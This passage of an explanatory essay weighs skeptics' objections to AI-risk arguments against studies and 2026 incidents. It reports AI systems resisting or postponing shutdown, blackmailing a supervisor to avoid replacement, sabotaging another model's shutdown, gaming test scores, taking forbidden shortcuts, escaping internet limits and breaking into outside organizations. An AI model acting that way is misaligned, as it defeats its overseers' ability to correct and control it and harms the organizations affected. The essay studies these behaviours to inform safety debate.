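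This explanation is close to Russell's argument, since his coffee robot also resists shutdown only because it would interrupt the task. The condition in which shutdown comes after the last problem supports LeCun's reply about the robot that has already delivered its coffee. So the quiz is evidence against a survival instinct, which Russell never claimed, and gives some support to the mechanism he described.

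One commenter on the post argued that the models had inferred that staying on was useful but gave explicit orders more weight. One of the researchers distinguished a narrow form of self-preservation, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would stop the current task, from a general form, in which training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the quiz was evidence only of the narrow form. The commenter replied that the narrow form was enough, because a model that reaches the same conclusion in every conversation will act much like one with a lasting drive.

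They disagreed most about what follows if plain instructions work. The researcher thought much of the difficulty of alignment would go away if people could simply write "obeying shutdown comes first" and have the model obey. The commenter doubted that anybody could list every harmful shortcut in advance. The experiment supports the researcher about the one shortcut his instructions named, but it provides no evidence about shortcuts nobody thought to mention, which are the ones Russell worries about.

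### Blackmail at a fictional company

In one of Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor would shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested 16 major models in scenarios of this kind and that models exhibited self-preserving behavior.

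One version of the experiment is hard to explain by unclear instructions alone. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quoted Anthropic's finding that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement system shared their aims. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes argued that their removal must be bad for the company, sometimes expressed distrust of the executive, and sometimes simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

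The main weakness is the scenario. Uuk and colleagues point out that it made a harmful act the only way to preserve the goal, so a model may have been solving the puzzle it was given. Such a test shows what a model will do in that situation, but not how often the situation will arise.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario on two of Alibaba's Qwen models that had been further trained to accept facts stated in their prompts. Without a goal, the models blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs. A goal that put results above ethics raised this to 23 of 60, but no other goal raised it, including one about providing uninterrupted service to clients. This is a problem for the instrumental reading, under which a goal should matter whenever shutdown would interfere with it. In this test, the models seem to have responded more to permission to behave badly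 than to having something to protect. Telling them the scenario was real made no clear difference, though they had rarely remarked that it was a test even without being told this.

### What reinforcement learning does

In theory, self-protective habits might be most likely to appear during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. In 2025 He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that tests whether a model's answers contain reasoning about evading shutdown, deceiving people, copying itself and similar subgoals. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the tasks to 16 versions of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive points in its training.

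After the model had learned from example answers, 25 percent of its responses contained such reasoning. The share rose to 38 percent after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 46 percent early in reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as those for correct math. It then fell to 12 percent in the finished model. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 36 percent at the start to 22 percent at the end.

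The prediction that reinforcement learning steadily strengthens these tendencies failed here. The amount of such reasoning nearly doubled and then dropped by three-quarters during ordinary training. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI model graded the answers. When Alparslan and colleagues added a second AI judge, the two judges agreed on only 55 percent of the answers at the peak, hardly better than a coin toss, but on 88 percent at the end. The tasks also measure what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do.

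### Tests that look more like work

Several studies from 2026 test models on ordinary tasks instead of fictional crises. In the largest, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into the record of an AI agent partway through a task. They took 50 tasks from each of two standard tests and 50 from a collection of real sessions with software developers. They inserted each of six kinds of request at ten points in every task and tested seven current models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from a trusted operator.

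The agents failed to stop in 0.8 percent of cases in the first set of coding tasks, 3.6 percent in the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 percent in the real sessions. These rates are far below those in Palisade's quiz, but no model complied every time. In the real sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed the request. Some agents wrote that they wanted to finish. The open model Kimi K3, for instance, confirmed one request but postponed shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

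Biyani and colleagues also ran the requests without the signature check, and planted fake stop requests in files that the agents read during their work. The Terminal-Bench 2 results show why an agent might have a good reason to ignore an order.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
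| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned shutdown requests and none of the signed ones, so its apparent resistance was probably mostly caution about who was giving the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests. An agent that anyone can halt is easy to sabotage, as in the off-switch paper's example of a self-driving car with a toddler at the switch. Shutdown rates therefore mean little unless the model can tell who is asking. Even then, this experiment tested only the agent's next response, and most of the commands never ran.

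In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested a wider range of behavior. They gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a useful shortcut that was normally forbidden, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. Telling the models that success was critical had little effect, but when the approved procedure could not work, the rate of shortcut use rose by 15.7 percentage points. This fits the coffee example, since breaking a rule is most useful when following it means certain failure.

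Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (2026) found that Gemini misbehaved in 2 to 3 percent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 percent when the AI running the simulation tried to provoke it. The researchers also gave Gemini real work on Google's internal safety software, where a hostile model could have weakened the tools that monitor it. Some Gemini models did so when prompts gave them a hidden goal or urged them to act independently, but none did without special prompting. A study that Jannes Elstner summarized on the Alignment Forum also found rates of misbehavior near zero by default, with a maximum of 3 percent in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence and ambition could produce high rates, but prompts from real commercial products rarely did.

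*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports a result that seems to conflict with the earlier Google study. In a scenario where a spreadsheet recommended replacing the model, deleting one sentence about wiping its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cut sabotage from 6.2 to 0.2 percent. In the earlier study's math quiz, a threat to wipe the model had made no difference, perhaps because the quiz also contained an explicit order to comply. Someone who thinks models try to preserve themselves can point out that the threat mattered when there was no such order. But the sentence about wiping the weights also strongly hints that the scenario is a story about an AI resisting replacement.

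### Role-play and models that notice the test

Language models learn from human writing, in which stories about machines fighting to survive are common. When Gemini detected that a scenario was fictional, it tended to play the part of the misaligned AI. This may explain much of the drama in the blackmail scenario.

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that seven AI models protected other models from shutdown (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Fortune). The models inflated another model's test scores or interfered with its shutdown, although the prompt didn't ask them to. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7 percent of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused and called the shutdown unethical. Instrumental convergence doesn't predict this behavior very well, because shutting down another model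 need not interfere with an agent's own task. Dawn Song, who led the work, said nobody on her team knew the cause, and the team's paper lists role-play and an overly broad idea of harm among the possibilities.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' answers were consistent, since consistency is harder to fake than polite answers. They asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one, across 1,000 scenarios with the same data in both roles. Thirteen models favored whichever system they were playing more than 40 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 did so in 61 percent of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5 percent.

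This could be a bias toward survival, or the models could be arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned them. Some evidence favors the second explanation. Letting a model reason for longer usually reduced the effect, and a Qwen model built to reason scored 33 percent, compared with 77 percent for its counterpart. If models protected themselves because they had worked out that survival was useful, more reasoning should have strengthened the effect. Sonnet's low score suggests that training can largely remove the bias.

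Behavior that comes from role-play can still do harm, even though role-play makes a test a bad guide to a model's motives. If an agent deletes a company's file, it matters little to the company whether the agent was role-playing. One of the Google researchers wrote that a model whose behavior is too sensitive to trigger phrases effectively has a misalignment problem, because people won't manage to avoid every trigger.

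Models that recognize a test pose a different problem, since recognition can push the measured rate either way. If a model notices the test in a share a of runs, the measured rate is

a × (rate when it notices) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

If a model notices that it is being tested in 60 percent of runs, its overall rate of misbehavior can be misleading in either direction. A model that never misbehaves when it notices, but misbehaves in 10 percent of the other runs, will score 4 percent and look safer than it is. A model that plays along with the scenario and misbehaves in 30 percent of the runs where it notices, but in only 1 percent of the rest, will score about 18 percent and look far more dangerous than it is.

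*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the models it tested considered, in a majority of runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model too often mentioned being tested. Google's researchers found that awareness of being tested usually made Gemini behave better, but occasionally worse, as when it concluded that the test measured its skill at deception.

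*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In its account, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and researchers thought that conversation with apes was close. Then Herbert Terrace reviewed hours of video of his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues thought that studies of scheming AI relied too much on anecdotes, lacked proper controls, and described models as if they had human motives. They stressed that they wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously. Their criticism fits the blackmail story well but applies much less to *Instrumental Choices* or *ShutdownMod*, which have large samples and comparison conditions.

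### What is left of the two objections

On the first objection, the experiments support the theory. Several models dodged a shutdown notice to finish a math quiz, though nobody had set out to make them do so. LeCun's fallback position, that competent designers can outweigh a machine's reason to resist, has held up fairly well. One clear sentence ended the resistance in Google's runs, and a signed request stopped current models about 98 percent of the time. The objection is therefore only partly answered. A skeptic can fairly say that no experiment has found a stable goal of survival that a model carries from one conversation to the next. Uuk and colleagues, several of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, graded 19 studies and called the evidence for self-preservation only "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and covers models only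 up to mid-2025.

The experiments also partly answer Cegłowski's objection. They contradict both the claim that the behavior couldn't happen and the presentation of the blackmail story as a glimpse of a machine fighting for its life. They provide much less evidence about the later steps of the argument, where the machine has to win. Uuk and colleagues note that for the most dangerous behaviors, a fully realistic test may be one that no responsible researcher could run.

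## Would a clever machine misunderstand its instructions? What language models show

Kimi K3 understood a shutdown request, confirmed that it was genuine, and still put off shutting down. Many older stories about AI risk describe a different failure, in which a machine causes a catastrophe by following an order literally when its owner meant something else. Pinker thinks these stories are self-refuting.

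### Too clever to be so stupid

Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which Pinker adapted from *Enlightenment Now* in 2018, retells some of these stories. In one, a machine told to control the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, a machine asked for human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker says such stories need two absurd premises. People would have to be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. The machine would have to be able to rewire brains and still cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He argues that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are both part of intelligence. He says a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy.

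The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) had already made much the same objection to the idea of a machine that turns everything into paper clips. He wrote that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans". He accepted a mild version of the worry. After he buys a plane ticket, websites keep showing him ads for flights to the same city, but he blamed this on poor design rather than dangerous ability.

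His essay also seems to be the source of the remark about horses that Russell listed without attribution. Brooks thought nobody would ever prove much about large AI systems, because big teams working for years couldn't prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without any theorems about them. This argument is better than the version in *Human Compatible* because it addresses whether people need proofs to live safely with something powerful, but it assumes that AI will be about as manageable as a horse.

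Pinker and Brooks are probably right that a superintelligent machine would understand what people meant. But their conclusion follows only if the machine would also do what people meant.

### Understanding without caring

Russell rejects that step in his reply to Brooks. He argues that if the best plan for achieving a machine's goals causes problems for people, the designers must have left something people value out of those goals. The machine may know about the problems, but they are "none of its concern". This shows that Brooks's scenario is consistent, but not that anyone would build such a machine, which Brooks had also denied.

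Pinker's own essay contains the best argument against his conclusion. He accuses people who fear robots of confusing intelligence with motivation, and argues that a clever machine need not want to conquer anybody. By the same reasoning, it need not want to do what its owner meant. Working out a speaker's intentions may well be part of intelligence, but acting on them depends on motivation.

### Pinker and Russell in 2020

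Pinker and Russell agreed about a good deal when they discussed this on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Both accepted that intelligence doesn't determine goals, though Pinker called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for an idea of Hume's. Pinker agreed that a very powerful optimizer with a single goal would be a menace. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and thought people would then either restrict further development or find a way to make the machines safe. He compared the two of them to people who both expect sunshine tomorrow but disagree about how to make sure of it.

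The two sides often talked past each other over the word "intelligent". Russell complained that Pinker used it to mean behaving as people would wish, which removes the problem by definition without showing how to build such a machine. Pinker replied that a machine pursuing one goal at any cost would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell has the better argument, because calling a dangerous machine stupid does not make it any less dangerous.

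They also disagreed about whether the number of goals matters. Pinker pointed out that designers give even a car more than one goal, since they add brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell called this a red herring, because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave things out. Nobody who lists human values thinks to mention the color of the sky, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimizer will typically push whatever is left out to an extreme, because doing so helps it achieve the goals it was given.

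#### What one omission costs

Made-up numbers show when this matters. Suppose people care equally about ten things, a machine has 100 units of resources to divide among them, and the value of each thing is the square root of what it receives. The best division gives each of them 10 units:

10 × √10 ≈ 31.6.

If the designers forget one of the ten, the machine gives it nothing and gives the others 11.1 units each:

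9 × √11.1 ≈ 30.

The loss is only about 5 percent. But if people need some of everything, so that the total value is the product of the ten amounts, forgetting one reduces the total to zero.

In Russell's argument, catastrophe therefore follows only if designers forget something essential, such as breathable air. The color of the sky probably isn't essential. Pinker could say that nobody would forget the air. Russell answers that a superintelligent machine would think of actions people can't conceive of, so designers might not realize which essential things its plan would affect.

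#### Whether anyone would be so foolish

Pinker kept returning to the stories, asking whether AI researchers really needed a warning against building an all-powerful machine whose only goal was to make people happy. Russell suggested that Pinker write out the correct goal in his next paper, so that Bostrom and others could look for ways it would fail. Russell also doubted that testing would catch every mistake. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuitry.

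Russell's best example came from an argument with LeCun, who had told him that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, which meant training a system to get as many clicks as possible. LeCun said Facebook had given that up years ago, and when Russell asked why, he said it was the incorrect objective. This is Russell's account, but it is a good reply to Pinker's premise about foolish designers, because competent engineers had done what Pinker thinks nobody would do. But Facebook noticed the mistake and changed the objective, as Pinker would expect.

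Russell also used the inventor Danny Hillis's comparison of the fossil fuel industry to an AI system with a badly designed objective. Pinker thought there was a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. The two explanations are nearly the same, because damage that nobody pays for is missing from the objective. The industry is also full of intelligent people who can understand a harm and go on causing it, so it's a fair example of understanding without caring. But because the example involves people, it gives us little evidence about what training does to a machine.

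Pinker had earlier turned Russell's argument around, saying that if the world is too complicated for designers to foresee every failure, it is also too complicated for a machine to foresee everything people will do. A machine would have to learn about the physical world through experiments, which take time. Russell agreed that some of the powers people imagine are physically impossible, but he did not think this ruled out a machine with serious global effects. Pinker's point counts more against the strong claim, which requires the machine to win almost every time.

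Pinker also suggested how reasoning might lead to morality. Someone whose interests depend on how others treat him can't persuade them that only his own interests count, so he has to accept something like the Golden Rule. This reasoning might apply to a machine that needs people's cooperation, but Russell worries about a machine that could manage without them and so would have no such reason to accept the rule.

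Earlier in the conversation, both men had doubted that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, would produce real understanding by itself. Pinker complained that if you asked a digital assistant for nearby fast-food restaurants that weren't McDonald's, it listed McDonald's. Russell thought progress would stall unless researchers brought back older ideas about reasoning and knowledge.

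### GPT-4 and the burning building

Three years later, chatbots could handle a request like that easily. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) said this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger more hopeful. He wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

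Barnett argued that one part of the alignment problem, which MIRI called the value identification problem, looked easier than MIRI had expected. He took the problem to be specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. MIRI had said this would be hard because human values are complex. But developers could now ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad, and its answers were approaching the quality of an average person's.

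A year after first making his argument, Barnett restated it more simply. Around 2015, he said, people who worried about AI commonly imagined that a general AI would follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but language models are fairly general and usually do what the user meant. Many readers had thought he was claiming that MIRI expected a superintelligence not to understand human values. He had not claimed this, and he blamed his own careless wording for the misreading. He also had not claimed that GPT-4 cares about human values.

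Much of the dispute is about a parable. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about any outcome its user specifies. The user, who is in a wheelchair, wants to save his mother from a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he shows it a photograph of her and asks it to increase her distance from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish "smaller than an entire human morality" is safe.

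It is hard to imagine a recent chatbot making the mistake in this story. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the story denying that he had ever thought a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. He said the story wasn't literally about AI. It was meant to show how much information it takes to describe what people want, which matters because somebody has to get a superintelligence to want the same things.

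### What MIRI wrote before language models

The older texts that Barnett quotes support MIRI on the question of understanding. Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" argued that a superintelligence that fully understood human values would still act on whatever goals its programmers gave it. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that building a system clever enough to work out the intended goals isn't sufficient. It gave the example of people, who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway.

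But the texts also support Barnett, because MIRI treated describing what people want as a hard problem in its own right. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares said the critical work was both designing a process that learns what people value and making the system act on the result.

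MIRI's researchers also seem to have expected machines to take much longer to understand language. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's quip that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

So Barnett is right that MIRI expected two difficulties and that one of them has shrunk. Soares now says the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. That fairly describes what remains, but it gives the other difficulty less weight than he gave it in 2017. MIRI is right that its main conclusion never depended on the machine being ignorant. In its 2017 agenda, MIRI even proposed the kind of solution that worked. It said that nobody could write down human intentions by hand, but that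 a system might learn them from data, as programs learn to recognize cats.

Some reviewers of Barnett's post agreed with his account of the history. One thought the whole field had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023, and that the defensive replies came from people who had forgotten what they used to believe. Another called the post extremely important but badly executed, and thought Barnett's confrontational tone had probably kept the discussion from making progress on why experts disagree about how hard alignment is.

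#### Why a good judge may not be enough

A model that judges outcomes as well as an ordinary person may still be a poor goal for a superintelligence. MIRI and others had worried about *edge instantiation*, the tendency for the option an optimizer ranks highest to be an extreme case where the description of the goal no longer matches what was intended. Suppose a judge wrongly gives top marks to one harmful plan in every thousand. If someone shows the judge ten plans, there is about a 1 percent chance that one of them is such a plan. A machine that searches 10,000 plans for the highest score will find about ten such plans and may well choose one. Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary requests, where few people search that hard for a loophole.

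Good behavior by weak models also fits the pessimists' theory. Bostrom predicted in *Superintelligence* that AI systems would seem safer as they got smarter, until one was clever enough for its goals to become dangerous. Its earlier good behavior could be sincere. In one of his examples, a machine wants to please the project's sponsor and serves him well until it works out that electrodes in his brain would please him more. Barnett could fairly reply that good behavior doesn't support this theory. He asked people only to think alignment somewhat easier than before, and helpful models are a modest reason to do so.

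### When a model understands the task and games the score

METR provides a better test of the gap between understanding and caring. Its reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes on very long tasks as illegitimate. A model that can work for hours on a software project can usually describe the project's purpose, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of these cases. However, the figure doesn't show what the models were aware of in each run, and it covers only very long tasks, where the scoring may have more loopholes.

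Misunderstanding is an even less likely explanation in two of the experiments on shutdown and forbidden shortcuts. In most cases where an agent failed to stop during a real coding session, it had already confirmed that the request was genuine, and the agents that took forbidden shortcuts had been given an approved procedure. These failures were uncommon, and the agents that failed to stop mostly seem to have been trying to finish their work. But Pinker's argument implies that such failures should disappear as models get better at interpreting instructions, and today's models interpret instructions very well.

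Training can reward this behavior without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 programming tasks and scores its answers with automatic tests, which a program can fool on 10 of the tasks. A model that always does what the developer meant, and succeeds 60 percent of the time, gets 60 points. A model of the same ability that cheats wherever cheating works gets 54 points on the 90 sound tasks and all 10 points on the others, for a total of 64, so the scoring favors it. The second model also needs to understand more, since it has to recognize what the tests check as well as what the developer wanted.

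This example illustrates a pressure to cheat. Its strength in practice depends on how many tests have flaws and what else the developer rewards. Developers also train models on people's judgments of their answers, and people usually mark cheating down when they notice it. If the developer fixes the ten flawed tests, cheating no longer has an advantage. A model that cheats on a test may have learned nothing more general than a habit of passing tests.

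Pinker and Brooks therefore exposed a real gap, and their objection has been only partly answered. Their case against the scenario in which a machine wrecks the world by taking an order literally remains unanswered, and the success of language models has strengthened it. But it doesn't show that a machine that understands people will be safe, because a model can know what its user wanted and do something else.

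This answer makes the proponents' case harder to argue. Russell could derive the danger of a fixed objective on paper, since a machine pursuing it would tend to push whatever the designers left out to an extreme. Nobody writes down a language model's objective in that way, and several different motives could earn it the same rewards. A model might be trying to help its user, win approval or get a high score, or it might have only habits that don't amount to a goal. Proponents have to say which of these training tends to produce and whether it would persist in a much more capable system, and neither they nor the skeptics have a well-tested theory that answers these questions.

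Good behavior doesn't prove that a model is honest either. If a developer fixes every loophole that reviewers find and the next model is caught cheating less often, that model may be more honest, or it may be better at finding loopholes the reviewers missed.

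## Pulling the plug, boxes and safety culture: what the incidents show

People may not need to know whether a model is honest if they can stop it whenever they like. They control the electricity, own the building, and have long experience managing dangerous technology. Many skeptics find this more reassuring than any theory about a machine's motives. In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organizations' computers, which provides some evidence about how well these protections work.

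### Neil deGrasse Tyson and the plug

Tyson, who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York, used to say he had nothing to fear from AI. If a machine got unruly, he would unplug it or, "since this is America," shoot it. Russell says perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, too, is "we can always just switch it off". Alan Turing had considered turning off the power "at strategic moments", though he had little confidence in it.

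Russell compares relying on the off switch to trying to beat AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. This describes how hard it is to outplay a much better player, but unlike Go players, who start with an empty board, people start out owning the machine and its power supply. AlphaGo could not have stopped anyone from cutting the power to its computers.

The writer Sam Harris put Tyson's remark to Yudkowsky in *AI*, an episode of his podcast released on 6 February 2018. According to MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), Yudkowsky answered that Tyson should imagine himself inside the box, smarter than the person pointing the gun. Tyson wouldn't demand money and an internet connection, because that would get him shot, and a clever machine would likewise avoid giving anyone a reason to unplug it.

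Yudkowsky then described a game he had played years earlier. A member of a mailing list had said he could always refuse to let an AI out of its box. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in an online chat for a couple of hours and pay the man $10 if he held out. Afterwards the man announced that he had let Yudkowsky out. The person who ran the list still thought not even a superintelligence could persuade him, so he played for $20 and also let Yudkowsky out.

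The players agreed never to reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky's point was that nobody can foresee everything a smarter opponent might try, which he now calls cognitive uncontainability. People in the Middle Ages who saw the design for an air conditioner wouldn't have known that it would cool a room, because it relies on physical laws they hadn't discovered. He thinks the human brain is poorly understood in the same way, and that treating it as secure is "loony".

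The games are good evidence against anyone who says nothing could persuade him, since two people said roughly that and were wrong. But they are weak evidence of how often a real guard would give in, because the players had little at stake. The secrecy prevents anyone else from judging whether an ordinary precaution, such as requiring two guards to agree, would have helped. Yudkowsky has also written that he played three more games for larger sums and lost two.

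Tyson listened to the podcast and changed his mind. On 13 February 2018 he moderated a public debate on AI, and at the end he told the audience about an "epiphany" he had had two days earlier, according to the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018). He had forgotten Yudkowsky's name, and he remembered the lesson as "It gets out of the box every time", which is stronger than Yudkowsky's record supports. But he explained the idea well. If chimpanzees suspect that a room is dangerous and refuse to go in, a person can toss in a banana, which the chimpanzees hadn't imagined.

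He seems to have stopped worrying. At the Rev 4 conference, apparently in 2023, he accepted that AI needed some checks and balances but dismissed the idea of machine overlords, according to InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt*, a critical reply to his talk.

On 17 March 2026 Tyson went much further than he had in 2018. He closed that year's Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate, whose panel included Nate Soares and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, by siding with Soares about superintelligence. He wanted work on medicines and other useful AI to continue, but he called the superintelligence branch lethal and said, "No one should build it." He wanted everyone to agree to that by treaty. The American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026) includes a transcript, and TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* reports that the talk circulated widely online.

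Tyson based his hope for a treaty on the Cold War, when the prospect that everybody would die led the superpowers to negotiate. The comparison is imperfect because both sides knew what nuclear weapons did to cities, while nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do. Some influential people, including Schmidt, also think people could contain one.

Tyson's latest remarks sound more relaxed. In TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026), published on 17 September, he tells people who fear doomsday to slow down. He thinks nobody should pull the plug on AI just because it might kill everyone, since it can still improve people's lives in many ways. This is compatible with his remarks in March, when he also wanted most AI to continue.

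Tyson has no special knowledge of AI, so his change of mind is little evidence about the danger. But he was one of the best-known advocates of the plug objection, and a direct reply persuaded him to drop it, which rarely happened in this dispute.

### The break-ins and the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article, says nobody knew about the attack until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

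METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

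On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run.

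| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | What the company did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it | Contained the agents and paused some training for two weeks |
| Anthropic models breached three organizations | From April | 30 July | Halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
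| OpenAI agents probed US government sites | Summer | September | Paused training of its latest models |
| OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | Stopped the run and paused other work on its most capable models |

Companies may have discovered these events before they disclosed them. Even so, the public learned of Anthropic's earliest incident about three months after it happened.

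The pauses delayed the companies' work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI extended its pause to testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

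### Whether the switch worked

The skeptics can find a good deal of support in these events. The agents' aims seem to have been narrow. Agents that attack a company to find out how a test is scored are behaving very badly, but they aren't trying to take over the world. Researchers have found staged situations where models avoid shutdown, but in these real incidents people stopped the systems without having to fight for control of a data center.

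A switch is useful only if someone presses it soon enough, however. The protection works when

time to notice + time to act < time the machine needs to do irreversible harm.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and OpenAI identified its agents as the source about nine days after it began. OpenAI was able to contain the agents, but it did so a week after the break-in was over.

That delay wouldn't matter much if a catastrophe took months, as Pinker's remarks about slow experiments in the physical world suggest, for example because a machine had to build factories. It would matter a great deal if most of the harm happened inside computers, where the agents worked much faster than the people looking for them. The July agents were far less capable than the machine Yudkowsky imagined, which would give people no reason to suspect it. Yet they posted tens of thousands of messages on a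 shared board and were exposed only after an outside company complained.

Switching off a machine is also harder once people depend on it. At the March debate, Tyson said that people absorb each advance in AI into ordinary life, and that nobody worries about satellite navigation any more. He meant this as reassurance about most kinds of AI. But pausing a system that runs hospitals or payments would itself do harm. The 2026 incidents mostly tested the easier case, in which a company can pause an unreleased model without inconveniencing many people.

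The objection that people can just unplug the machine has held up for existing systems, which counts against anyone who describes the 2026 incidents as the start of a takeover. But it is not a general assurance, because it assumes that people will notice the problem in time and be willing to turn the machine off, and a more capable machine would make both less likely.

### Boxes that leak

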